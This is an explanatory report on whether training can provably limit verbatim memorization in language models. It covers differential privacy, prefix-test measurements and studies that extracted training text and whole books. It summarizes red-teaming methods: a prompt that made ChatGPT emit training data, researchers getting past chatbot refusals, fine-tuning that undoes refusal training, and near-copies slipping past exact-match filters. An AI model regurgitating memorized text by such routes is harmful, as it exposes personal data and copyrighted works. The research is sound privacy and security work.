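# Can training procedures provably bound verbatim memorization without destroying usefulness?

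## Verbatim memorization and what it would mean to bound it

A large language model is a program trained on a very large collection of documents to continue text. Most of what it learns is general, such as grammar, common facts, and the usual structure of a contract or recipe. But if a user supplies the opening of a particular news story or novel, the model sometimes continues it in the original words. This is verbatim memorization, which means that someone can recover a passage of the training text from the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), word for word or nearly so.

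People want to limit verbatim memorization to protect privacy, because text gathered from the web contains names, phone numbers and other personal details that a model may repeat to a stranger. Copyright is another reason, because a long verbatim passage is the clearest kind of copying, and the *New York Times* has sued OpenAI and Microsoft over such copying.

Developers can try to reduce memorization in many ways and then check how much remains. It is harder to prove mathematically that a training procedure limits how much any one passage can affect the model. Whether a model trained with such a guarantee can still be useful depends a good deal on the definitions of "memorization", "bound" and "useful".

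### Tokens, training and probability

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Before training, developers divide their text into training sequences, each with a set number of tokens. *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a model with 1 billion weights that Google trained under a formal guarantee, using sequences of 1,024 tokens. A long document spans several sequences, and several short documents can share one.

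At each gradient step, the training program takes a batch of sequences, has the model predict every token from the ones before it, and computes the loss, a number that grows with the error of those predictions. It then computes the gradient, which gives the change in the loss that would follow from a small change in each weight, and moves all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. VaultGemma's training took 100,000 steps, each on a batch of roughly 518,000 sequences. This procedure does not distinguish learning a general pattern from storing a sentence, since both lower the loss. In *SoK*, a survey of memorization research, Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis (2023) consider it nearly impossible to draw a line between the two.

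Given the text so far, the trained model outputs a probability for each token in its vocabulary. After "once upon a", a model trained on fairy tales will probably favor "time". A separate rule then picks the next token. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely one, while sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities, so the same prompt can lead to different continuations.

The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it, so it shrinks quickly as the passage gets longer. If a model gives each of 50 tokens a probability of 90%, the whole passage has a probability of about 0.5%. At 99% per token, it has a probability of about 60%. A model therefore reliably reproduces a long passage only when it is close to certain of nearly every token. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) build their account of memorization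 on this in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*. They look for passages whose probability under a model is too high to be explained by the general predictability of language.

### Memorization, extraction and regurgitation

*The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025), a survey, lists several competing definitions. *The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) gives the most careful set for this report's purposes. Under its definitions, a model has memorized a piece of training data when someone can reconstruct from it a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that piece, by any method, including methods not yet invented. Regurgitation is narrower, and occurs when the model outputs such a copy, whether or not the user wanted one. Extraction is regurgitation that the user intended to cause. For example, a chatbot regurgitates a *Times* investigation if it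 returns four paragraphs of the article when someone asks about New York's taxi trade. It is also extraction if a lawyer pastes in the first half of the article to get the second half and the chatbot outputs it.

Memorization happens during training, and the other two happen later, when the model produces text. A company can therefore suppress regurgitation and leave memorization exactly as it was. Cooper and Grimmelmann compare this to Google Books, which holds complete scans but shows searchers only snippets. A filter on a chatbot's output does much the same job. A guarantee about training is a guarantee about the scans, and it holds whatever filter the company adds or forgets to add. (Whether the weights are themselves a legal copy of the text is a separate dispute.)

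Models also retain more than word-for-word text. Cooper and Grimmelmann give the example of Stable Diffusion, which returned a slightly grainy version of a photograph from its training set when given the name Ann Graham Lotz, as a case of memorization. Another image generator, asked for Darth Vader having a bike accident in Telford, produced a recognizable Vader in a scene that no training image shows. They don't count this as memorization, though the character may raise separate copyright problems.

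Text behaves similarly. *FictionalQA* (2025) reports that models very often learn facts and styles without memorizing verbatim any document that contains them. This matters because if models could learn facts only by storing the documents, any strong bound on verbatim memorization would also bound knowledge. The separation seems less clear for a fact that appears in only one document.

### The prefix test

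Most measurements of memorization use one simple experiment. The experimenter takes a 100-token passage from the training data, gives the model the first 50 tokens and checks whether it produces the other 50. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) uses the common technical name, discoverable extraction; "prefix test" is plainer. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) treats the 50/50 split as the usual convention, but experimenters have also used prefixes of up to 500 tokens, or halves of 32.

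A model's output can match its training text exactly or approximately. In the VaultGemma tests, an exact match meant all 50 tokens were the same, and an approximate match meant the continuation was within an edit distance of 10%. Edit distance counts the insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into the other, so an approximate match could have up to about five changed tokens out of 50.

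A threshold much shorter than 50 tokens, or about 37 words, can count predictable text as memorized. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, criticizes a study that counted runs of five words, since a capable model could write "two cups on the table" without having seen the book. Cooper and colleagues tested whether the open model OLMo 2 32B could complete Wikipedia passages with the correct 10-token endings. It completed about 7.5% of the passages from its training data, and it completed passages it had never trained on roughly 24% as often, so about a quarter of the apparent memorization at that length was ordinary predictability. A chatbot's output is also not evidence of memorization if the chatbot is only obeying the instruction "repeat after me."

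The test can also miss memorized text. Experimenters usually run it with greedy decoding, which gives a single yes or no. Hayes and colleagues describe a passage for which Pythia 12B, under greedy decoding, got the first 36 tokens of the ending right but missed the next because the correct token was only its second choice. When the model instead sampled each token from its 40 most likely choices, it produced the entire ending with probability 16.2%. A user would need about six tries on average to extract a passage that the standard test classifies as not extractable.

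Their remedy is to ask how likely the passage is to appear at least once in n tries. If p is the chance on a single try, then the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n, and the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

A passage with a 1% chance per try has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 100 tries, and about 95% in 300. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) gives the example of the "careless people" quotation, which Llama 1 30B completes about 35.2% of the time. The chance of at least one completion in five tries is 89%. Experimenters can calculate these figures without generating any text, by multiplying the model's probabilities for each token of the true ending to get the chance per try. Hayes and colleagues checked this method on 250 passages against 1,000 generations each, and the results agreed. They don't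 name safe values for n, the number of tries, and p, the chance of at least one appearance, reasonably arguing that a stock phrase and a credit card number call for different tolerances.

Even this version misses passages that a model has memorized but almost never produces. For the much larger Llama 3.1 70B, Cooper and colleagues compared books that the model had probably trained on with books that it had not. They found that a probability as low as 10⁻²⁷ for a 50-token ending could be high enough to support a claim of memorization, although no one could sample often enough to see that ending appear. In such a case, the weights contain some information about the passage that ordinary prompting will not extract, though another method might.

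### A rate, a rule and a theorem

People use the word "bound" for three different things. One is a measured rate, such as the share of sampled training passages that a model completes in the prefix test. A low rate is reassuring and often the only evidence available, but it is not an upper limit on memorization. Longer prefixes, more tries or better prompts can only add to the passages known to be memorized, and Cooper and colleagues stress that failing to extract a passage does not show that the model has not memorized it.

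Another is a rule about the data, deduplication, which removes repeated or nearly repeated text before training and so strictly limits how many copies of a passage the model sees. *How to DP-fy ML* (Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues, 2023), a practical guide to training with formal guarantees, mentions deduplication as an effective tool against memorization but sets it aside in a footnote because it doesn't provide the kind of guarantee the guide covers. Deduplication alone gives no guarantee about what the model does with the one copy that remains.

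The third is a theorem, and it is the only one that counts as a provable bound. It follows from how the training procedure works, so it holds for every passage it covers, including those nobody tested, and for every method of extracting text.

### Differential privacy

The best-developed theorem of this sort concerns differential privacy (DP), which cryptographers and statisticians devised for databases of personal records. The standard textbook, *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (Dwork and Roth, 2014), gives the example of a medical study that shows that smoking causes cancer. A smoker's insurance premium may rise as a result, but it would have risen whether or not that smoker took part. DP aims to guarantee roughly this for everyone in the data. Dwork and Roth describe the goal as "learning nothing about an individual while learning useful information about a population",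 which closely parallels learning from documents without storing any one of them.

The definition compares two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except that one of them has a single extra unit of data. A randomized procedure A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outcomes,

Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

In training, the outcome is the final weights, and S can be any collection of possible weights, such as all those that would make the model complete a certain passage. The number ε (epsilon) sets how far the two probabilities may differ. At ε = 0 the data have no influence on the outcome, so privacy is perfect and the model is useless. At ε = 2 the factor e^ε is about 7.4, so an outcome with a chance of one in a million without the unit has a chance of at most 7.4 in a million with it, plus δ. Ponomareva and colleagues report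 that deep learning practitioners commonly accept values up to 10, where the factor is about 22,000. A guarantee that loose does little by itself to limit outcomes that are not already very rare.

The number δ (delta) is an allowance for failure. It has to be very small, because a procedure that picked one record at random out of n and published it in full would satisfy the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n. VaultGemma's guarantee has ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰.

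The guarantee depends on the privacy unit, which is what counts as one unit of data. It might be a single training example or everything one person contributed. In *event-level privacy*, as defined by NIST, the US standards agency, it is one event, such as a transaction or a row in a table. For VaultGemma it is a 1,024-token sequence. A 100,000-word novel fills about 130 of these. If the same sequence occurs twice in the training data, Google's engineers count two units, so a widely copied passage gets a weaker guarantee than the one stated for a single sequence.

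Dwork and Roth call DP "a definition, not an algorithm". Its probabilities refer to the random choices the training procedure makes, which in practice are mostly the noise that the usual method adds at every gradient step. Nobody can therefore verify the guarantee by inspecting one finished model, because doing so requires knowing how the training procedure works. The guarantee is also based on a comparison between training runs. Usynin and colleagues favor a definition of memorization with the same structure, which they take from the computer scientist Vitaly Feldman. It measures how much better models do on an example, on average, when it is in the training data than when it is left out.

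Two training procedures with the same ε and δ can produce models that memorize very different amounts. In *Empirical Privacy Variance*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned existing models on small datasets, varying only the batch size, the number of steps and the learning rate, and adjusting the noise to keep the guarantee constant. One dataset consisted of profiles of invented authors, and they tested whether the model could name an author's genre. At ε = 8, some versions of Llama 2 7B got more than 80% of the genres right and others had learned almost nothing about them, although all of them had learned the task reasonably well. The secret was a fact in a dataset full of paraphrases, so the result does not carry over directly to verbatim passages. It does show that ε limits only a unit's worst-case influence, and that actual memorization can fall anywhere below that limit.

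### What "useful" means

Researchers often measure the effect on usefulness by a model's loss on text held out of training and by its benchmark scores. The loss, which is the most sensitive measure, is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each correct token. Lower is better, and a loss of 0.69 corresponds to a typical probability of one half. Benchmarks are closer to what users notice. Google's engineers compared VaultGemma with ordinary models on benchmarks including ARC-E (school science questions), HellaSwag (picking the sensible continuation of a short text) and TriviaQA (factual recall). TriviaQA seems the most likely of these to suffer when a model cannot retain details.

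The remaining measure is the extra compute and data a private model needs to match an ordinary one in quality. *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (2025) treats privacy, data and compute as three budgets, and a developer who is short of one can often compensate with more of another. Ponomareva and colleagues argue that for a model of fixed size, enough data and compute can often make a private version perform almost as well as an ordinary one. Any benchmark gap between the two therefore depends on the budget, so a fair comparison has to state the budget along with the scores.

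## Extraction from released and deployed models

Developers normally train language models without any formal guarantee against memorization. Since 2020, researchers have tried to extract training text from such models, first small research models and later commercial chatbots. They have recovered a great deal, although the amount varies enormously by model and by work.

### From GPT-2 to ChatGPT

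Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) showed in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* that a model can memorize individual passages even if, on average, it predicts its training text only slightly better than new text. Large language models were commonly thought to copy almost nothing because this average gap was small. For GPT-2, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion weights, the loss on training data was only about 10% lower than on other text. The researchers generated a large number of texts with GPT-2 and selected 1,800 that looked memorized, mainly because GPT-2 gave them a far higher probability than another model did. With help from GPT-2's creators, they confirmed that more than 600 of these were word-for-word training text. They tried 18 ways of generating and selecting candidates, and 67% of the candidates from the best one were memorized. One text contained a person's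 name, postal address, email address, phone number and fax number.

The 67% measures how well the attack selected candidates, not how much of GPT-2's training data it recovered. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) later estimated that the attack verifiably recovered only about 0.00001% of that data. The figure was so low partly because people had to check every candidate by hand.

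Nasr and colleagues automated the check for memorized text. They took nine models whose developers had published the training data, prompted each with random five-token snippets of Wikipedia, and had it generate a billion tokens. A program then found every run of at least 50 tokens that the output shared with the training data. To set that threshold, they compared training data with news articles written later, found no shared run longer than 25 tokens apart from quotations, and doubled that figure to be safe.

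Between 0.16% and 1.4% of the generated tokens belonged to such runs. The number of different 50-token sequences ranged from about 365,000 for the smallest model to 2.9 million for a 7-billion-weight model from the RedPajama project. One long passage contains many overlapping sequences, so the number of separate passages is probably much smaller. The totals also depended heavily on how much text the researchers generated. GPT-Neo 6B produced about 590,000 sequences in its first billion tokens and more than 30 million after 500 times as much output.

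Nasr and colleagues found a type of prompt that made ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, stop answering like an assistant and produce training text about 150 times as often as in normal use. Before that, it had seemed about 50 times more private than any earlier model. For $200 in fees they recovered more than 10,000 passages, verified against nine terabytes of public web text, and they estimated that a bigger budget would yield over ten times as many. The prompt worked on no other commercial model they tested. The recovered text must have been in ChatGPT's weights all along, so the chatbot's behavior, rather than a lack of memorized text, kept the rate low in normal use.

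### Text that a model never saw

A model might also complete a passage correctly without having trained on it, which would make some of these counts too high. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*. They trained models of up to 2.8 billion weights on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages and gave each model the first 25 tokens of every training document. Their 1.6-billion-weight model produced the next 25 tokens exactly for about 152,000 passages. They then deleted every exact occurrence of these passages from the data, trained again from scratch, and repeated the test. The retrained models still completed as many as 40% of the deleted passages.

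When the researchers searched the original data for a few randomly chosen surviving passages, they found a near-duplicate of every one, which the deletion had missed because it differed slightly. They then tried a much stricter filter, which removed any stretch of text that shared five consecutive tokens with a target passage. About 1% of the passages survived, mostly patterns that a model can continue without having seen them, such as counting in Roman numerals. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), which repeats the design with a 1-billion-weight model, reports that many of the passages the model could complete were software licenses and other boilerplate, which usually exist in many slightly different copies.

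So most of the 40% was memorization, though of near-copies, which makes deleting exact matches a less promising way to prevent copying. Liu and colleagues showed that this approach can fail badly. They trained existing models further on corrupted versions of a recent text, with random tokens swapped in or the capitalization scrambled. No corrupted version shared a long run of tokens with the original, yet many of the models could then reproduce the original.

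Cooper and colleagues count near-duplicates as training data, which removes most of the problem. For the remaining cases, where the text is merely predictable, they use a control group of unseen text, as in their test of 10-token endings. With 50-token endings, OLMo 2 32B exactly completed 0.74% of 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data, but only one of 5,000 passages from entries dated 2024, after its training data ended. That one passage turned out to overlap with the training data. Lucky guesses therefore seem very rare at 50 tokens, as long as the control text is comparable to the training text and absent from it.

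### Whole books from open-weight models

An average over random passages doesn't show how much of a particular book a model has memorized. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* measures memorization one book at a time. It uses 200 books from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that several developers have used for training. The researchers chose half at random and half by hand, and the hand-picked half included famous titles, obscure ones and works by authors who were suing Meta.

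For each book they moved a 100-token window forward ten characters at a time, which gives about 27,000 windows for *The Great Gatsby*. At each position they calculated the probability that each of 14 models with downloadable weights would pass the prefix test exactly, and they counted the ending as extractable from that model if the probability was at least 0.1%. A book's coverage is the share of its characters that fall inside at least one extractable ending.

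Most books had a coverage below 2%, even for Llama 3.1 70B, the Meta model with the highest coverage overall. That model can complete only about 0.6% of random passages from Books3. But its coverage of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* was about 96%, and it had memorized essentially all of George Orwell's *1984*. 43% of the Harry Potter book lies in endings that the model produces at least half the time, so the result isn't an artifact of the lenient threshold. *Sandman Slim*, by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors suing Meta, had a coverage under 0.4%. *The Alchemist*, from the random half of the sample, had a coverage of 49%, while two models of similar size from DeepSeek and Alibaba reached only 3.9% and 5.8% on the same book. Newer Llama models also tended to memorize more than older ones of the same size.

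The researchers also tried to extract a whole book from Llama 3.1 70B in a single run. They gave the model the opening characters "Mr. and Mrs. D" and let it continue from its own output, with minor help at the chapter breaks. It produced a nearly exact copy of the 304-page *Harry Potter* novel, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1. The researchers call this an extreme case that doesn't represent most of the books they tested.

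In one control, Phi 4, a Microsoft model not trained on whole copyrighted books, could complete only four small passages of a Ta-Nehisi Coates book. These contained widely copied quotations, including lines from the King James Bible and a 2004 speech by Barack Obama. A second control tested the Llama models on books from 2025, after their training data ended. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, no ending's probability came close to the 0.1% threshold. With the longer prefixes, the highest probability among the roughly 62,000 endings in one novel was about one in 10 quadrillion.

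All of these coverage figures are minimums. With 800 tokens of context instead of 50, coverage of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* rose from 12.5% to nearly 80%. Cooper and colleagues also tested for memorization with much lower thresholds, which they set using books the model had not seen. For *The Da Vinci Code*, the control was a newer book by the same author, with its quotations of older text removed. With Llama 3.1 70B, 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* exceeded the resulting threshold, but only 12.3% would come out word for word within 100,000 tries. Allowing changes in up to five tokens raises the recoverable share to at least 18.7%. The same study found almost no sign of memorization for the thriller *Killer Instinct*.

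The book studies don't establish why a model memorizes one book and not another. Repetition in the training data is the most obvious candidate, but testing it requires experiments that control the data.

### Commercial chatbots

Memorization is harder to measure in chatbots because they reply to a prompt instead of continuing it, so the prefix test mostly fails to extract text from them even when the weights contain it. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers nevertheless usually use this test in their release reports. The test's extraction rate is an average over sampled passages, and a rate below 1% is compatible with a model that has memorized several whole novels, as Llama 3.1 70B shows.

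In August and September 2025, Ahmed and colleagues instead gave four commercial systems the first sentence or two of a book and asked them to continue it word for word. If the reply was roughly right, they kept asking for more without supplying any further text from the book. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused until the researchers found a way around the refusals.

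To score the output, they designed a measure called near-verbatim recall, which is deliberately strict:

1. A program finds blocks of words that are identical, and in the same order, in the output and the book.
2. It joins blocks separated by at most two words and discards anything still shorter than 20 words.
3. It joins the remaining blocks across gaps of up to ten words and discards anything shorter than 100 words.
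4. It adds up the matching words in the surviving blocks, without the gaps, and divides by the length of the book.

Text that merely retells the plot scores zero, and so does a copied passage of 90 words. For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, the best runs gave these results:

| System | Near-verbatim recall | Longest block (words) | Cost of continuing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 | $119.97 |
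| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 | $1.37 |

Most attempts on the eleven in-copyright books recovered 10% or less. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the exception, recovering over 94% of four books, two of them in copyright (*Harry Potter* and *1984*) and two in the public domain. A low percentage can still be a lot of text, since 4.0% of *Harry Potter* is about 3,200 words and Grok 3's 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones* is about 3,700. The control was a novel published in July 2025, after all four systems' training data ended, and none of the systems got past the first step.

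The table doesn't rank the models by how much they memorized, because the researchers tuned the settings separately for each system and GPT-4.1's score mostly reflects when it refused, which for this book was at the end of the first chapter. They recovered more when they restarted at the beginning of each chapter and retried after refusals, so GPT-4.1's 4.0% is a lower bound that depends on the method as much as on the weights.

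The results also don't measure the risk to a typical user, because the researchers were deliberately trying to extract books and mostly chose ones that Llama 3.1 70B was known to have memorized. Few people would spend $120 to get a slightly flawed copy of a novel they could buy for much less. But models sometimes reproduce memorized text when nobody is trying to extract it. Carlini and colleagues found at least one memorized passage among the 1,000 sample texts that OpenAI had published to show what GPT-3 could do. Extraction experiments can't measure how often this happens in everyday use.

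### Refusals and filters

Companies reduce regurgitation mainly by training a chatbot to refuse and by filtering what it outputs. Neither removes text from the weights.

Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in two versions, a base model that only continues text and a chat version trained further to follow instructions. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) found in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* that the base model reproduced a good deal of the copyrighted books they tested, while the chat version reproduced hardly any. When they trained the chat version further on Haruki Murakami's novels, most of the copying came back, including text from books by other authors. Murakami's novels could not have supplied the other authors' text, so the chat version must have retained it.

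They saw the same pattern in commercial models. The ordinary version of GPT-4o never copied more than 26 words in a row, but further training on novels produced single copied passages of more than 460 words. Their larger claims, about what share of each book the models can reproduce, are weaker because they rest on the five-word matches that Cooper criticizes. By their own breakdown, most of the matched text lies in runs of fewer than ten words. Cooper accepts the long passages, however, as genuine extraction.

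Filters have a different weakness. GitHub's coding assistant Copilot has an option to block suggestions that match public code. In *Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) built a stricter filter to test how much protection exact matching can offer. Each time the model picks a token, the filter checks whether that token would complete a run of a set length, such as ten tokens, that occurs in the training data. If so, the model has to pick another. A complete filter of this kind provably bounds exact copying, because the model can never output such a run. For an 800-gigabyte dataset, a filter covering every ten-token run takes up only about 40 gigabytes, and one limited to repeated runs takes up 1.6. The researchers report no harm to the model's performance.

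But the bound covers only exact matches. When the filter blocked the original wording, models produced near-copies that a reader would regard as the same text, with a misspelled word, different punctuation or "&" in place of "and". Copilot's filter similarly let through a memorized function once the variable names had changed. Without a filter, Ippolito and colleagues found up to twice as many memorized passages when they counted near-copies as when they counted exact ones, though they warn that their similarity score can err in both directions. Any guarantee that defines copying as an exact match would also miss near-copies.

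A filter also protects only the service that runs it, since anyone who downloads a model's weights can run the model without one. People downloaded Llama 3.1 70B, which can recite nearly all of *Harry Potter*, 105,029 times from the model-sharing site Hugging Face in May 2025. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) reports that a German and a British court have disagreed on whether a model can itself be a copy of its training data.

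## Experiments on model size, repetition and prompt length

Llama 3.1 70B memorized *1984* but hardly any of *Sandman Slim*. The two books differ in age, fame, style and probably the number of copies online, and any of these could be the reason. To isolate a cause, researchers have to change one factor and hold the rest fixed. They have mostly done this for model size, the number of copies of a passage in the training data, and prompt length.

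### The 2022 baseline

Most later work starts from *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* by Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022). They tested the four GPT-Neo models, which have between 125 million and 6 billion weights and were trained on the Pile, an 825-gigabyte collection of text. They ran the prefix test on sequences of up to 500 tokens from the Pile and counted a sequence as memorized only if the model reproduced its last 50 tokens exactly. A random sample would have contained almost no heavily copied text, so they grouped sequences by number of copies, from 2 to about 900, and drew 1,000 from each group.

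The share of extractable sequences rose with the logarithm of model size, repetition and prompt length, so each doubling of any one of them added a roughly constant number of percentage points. A tenfold increase in model size added about 19 points, or nearly 6 per doubling. The 6-billion-weight model completed 33% of the sequences from 50 tokens of context and 65% from 450, which is about 10 points per doubling of the prompt. The models rarely completed sequences with only a few copies in the training data, but the 2.7-billion-weight model completed 53.6% of those with 100 copies, given 150 tokens of context.

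Larger models predict unseen text better, which could explain part of the effect of size. Carlini and colleagues therefore gave the same prompts to GPT-2 models, which had trained on different data. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the sequences, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40%. The sequences GPT-2 completed were mostly number sequences, repeated tokens and common phrases. The share completed by GPT-2 models barely grew with size, so the growth in GPT-Neo was mostly memorization.

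A longer prompt only reveals what the model has already memorized, while a larger model or an extra copy of a text in the training data increases memorization itself. The researchers suggest that companies could therefore make extraction harder by limiting prompt length.

When the researchers repeated the tests on other model families, larger models again memorized more, but the amount memorized differed greatly between families. OPT, a family trained on a deduplicated collection that partly overlaps with the Pile, memorized so little that its 66-billion-weight model completed a smaller share of the Pile than the smallest GPT-Neo. The researchers could not tell whether careful curation or a slight difference in the data was responsible. In T5, a family of models that learn to fill in deleted words, memorization did not always increase with the number of copies. T5 models memorized sequences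 with about 140 copies more often than sequences with 159 to 196. The first group was mostly whitespace, which is easy to predict.

### Why an average hides repeated text

Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, generated large amounts of text from models of 117 million to 1.5 billion weights, without prompts from the training data, and counted how often each 100-character sequence from the training data appeared in it. On average, a sequence with ten copies in the training data appeared about 1,000 times as often as a sequence with one. A model that reproduced its training data in exact proportion would have generated the repeated sequence only ten times as often. If the frequency follows a power of the number of copies, the power is roughly three, since 10³ = 1,000.

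The curve is probably this steep because the probability of a passage is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If extra copies raise the typical probability per token from 80% to 90%, the probability of a 50-token passage rises about 360-fold. The prefix test gives a gentler curve because each passage either passes or fails, so one that already passes can't raise the count further.

Either way, a small set of heavily copied passages can account for much of a model's memorization while hardly affecting the average. Suppose a corpus contains a million different passages, most of which occur once. In the table below, 54% is GPT-Neo's approximate rate at 100 copies, and the other numbers are invented for illustration.

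| Copies of each passage | Different passages | Share the model completes | Passages completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 989,000 | 0.1% | 989 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 10% | 1,000 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 54% | 540 |
| All | 1,000,000 | 0.25% | 2,529 |

A tester who samples at random from the million passages will find that the model can complete about 0.25% of them, although it can complete more than half of the thousand most-copied ones. A sample of 10,000 passages would include only about ten of that thousand, and the model would complete about five of those, so the tester would have little chance of noticing a pattern.

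The average also depends on how the tester samples. Someone who picks random positions in the corpus, instead of drawing from a list of different passages, will select each passage in proportion to its number of copies and would report about 5% for the same model, twenty times as much. A published memorization rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the testers chose the passages.

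### Inserting text at random

Both studies relied on duplicates already in the training data, and heavily copied text is unusual in other ways. Much of it consists of licenses, boilerplate and famous quotations, which may also be easier to predict. We can't tell from a released model whether it would have memorized the same license if the license had appeared only once. Experimenters can estimate the effect of repetition by randomly choosing how many copies of each passage to include, because apart from the number of copies, the passages then differ only by chance.

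In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) ran the largest such experiment discussed here so far. They trained models of 1 and 8 billion weights on 100 or 500 billion tokens of web text. They inserted passages from books and Wikipedia, invented biographies, chat logs and benchmark questions into that text, randomly assigning each item 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 copies. To keep the counts accurate, they first deleted 7,540 documents that overlapped with the insertions. The inserted text made up 0.08% of the smaller corpus, and models trained with it did about as well on general benchmarks as otherwise identical models trained without it.

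One of their measures is how well a simple test, based on the model's loss, can tell inserted passages from passages that they left out. The score is the chance that the test ranks a random inserted passage above a random omitted one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. For the 8-billion-weight model trained on 500 billion tokens, the scores were:

| Copies | Passages from little-read books | Invented biographies |
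|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| 16 | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| 64 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A single copy leaves almost no detectable trace on average, though the average could hide a few exceptions. Detection is also easier than extraction. In the 8-billion-weight model trained on the smaller corpus, four copies of a Wikipedia passage measurably lowered the loss, but it took 16 before the model reproduced passages noticeably more often when given their first 50 tokens.

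The larger model memorized passages from fewer copies than the smaller one did. The same number of copies produced weaker memorization in a corpus of 500 billion tokens than in one of 100 billion, so memorization depends more on a passage's frequency in the corpus than on its raw count. Wei and colleagues recommend "diluting" sensitive text by training on more data. That lowers the risk for any one passage, but a bigger corpus usually contains more sensitive passages too.

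They also took passages from popular and obscure books on Project Gutenberg, a library of free books. When passages were inserted the same number of times, popularity made no noticeable difference to memorization in the 1-billion-weight model and only a slight one in the larger model. This is some evidence that models memorize famous books because many copies and excerpts circulate, not because the books are famous. The test used short passages in fairly small models, though, so it can't show why Llama 3.1 70B memorized *1984*.

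### Single copies and near-copies

Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) argue in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* that a model must see many copies of a passage before memorizing it, at least for models of up to about 7 billion weights. This would make most private text fairly safe in practice. They examined sequences that the 6.9-billion-weight Pythia model, another open model trained on the Pile, appeared to have memorized despite seeing them very rarely. These were only 6% of the memorized sequences they examined, and more than half of them were templates whose variable parts were already in the prompt. Another fifth were variants of more common text, with different spacing or punctuation. The rest followed patterns, such as ordered numbers, that a model can continue without having seen them.

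They then tested single exposures directly by taking two Pythia models partway through their original training and inserting a new passage once. They continued training for 200 steps and checked every ten steps how much of the passage each model could reproduce. Even at its peak, the 6.9-billion-weight model reproduced an average of only about 12 tokens in a row. That was with batches of 128 sequences. The average fell as the batch grew, and Pythia's developers used batches of 1,024. Huang and colleagues conclude that a model of this size is extremely unlikely to memorize an arbitrary passage from one exposure.

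That result is an average over 16 passages, so it doesn't exclude rare exceptions, and larger models may need fewer exposures. The same study reports that memorization gets easier as models improve. When passages were repeated at a fixed rate, later checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) memorized longer stretches than earlier checkpoints did. The 2.8-billion-weight model also memorized more after 20 exposures than the 160-million-weight model did after 40.

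A passage that seems to occur once may also have many near-copies. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) searched the Pile for near-copies of sequences with a known number of exact copies. A tenth of the sequences with 32 exact copies also had more than 32 near-copies. The true numbers are probably higher, because the search covered only text that itself occurred more than once. According to *Merlin* (2026), a paper on removing duplicate text from prompts, the Mosaic Memory study found that a near-copy adds about 0.8 times as much to memorization as an exact copy. At that rate, a sequence with 32 exact copies and 32 near-copies would be memorized about as much as one with 58 exact copies.

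Counts of exact copies therefore understate a model's exposure to a passage, which makes the repetition curves from the Pile less exact than they look. This fits a result in *Train Once, Answer All*, which put ten experiments into one training run. The model completed 74.4% of the sequences in the relevant experiment without having been trained on verbatim copies of them.

### When models memorize during training

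The number of copies matters partly because models forget. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) followed 128 sequences through the training of Pythia models. The final model could complete half of them exactly, some with more than five copies in the training data and some with five or fewer. The other half were controls that the model could not complete, with similar numbers of copies.

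In the 1-billion-weight model, the loss on the memorized sequences separated from the loss on the controls within the first 1% of training. By step 10,000, the model's first choice was correct for more than 80% of the tokens it had to produce in the memorized sequences, almost twice the figure for the controls. The model's score on a basic grammar test first plateaued at about the same point. Verbatim memorization can therefore begin before a model has finished learning general patterns, and stopping training early might not avoid it.

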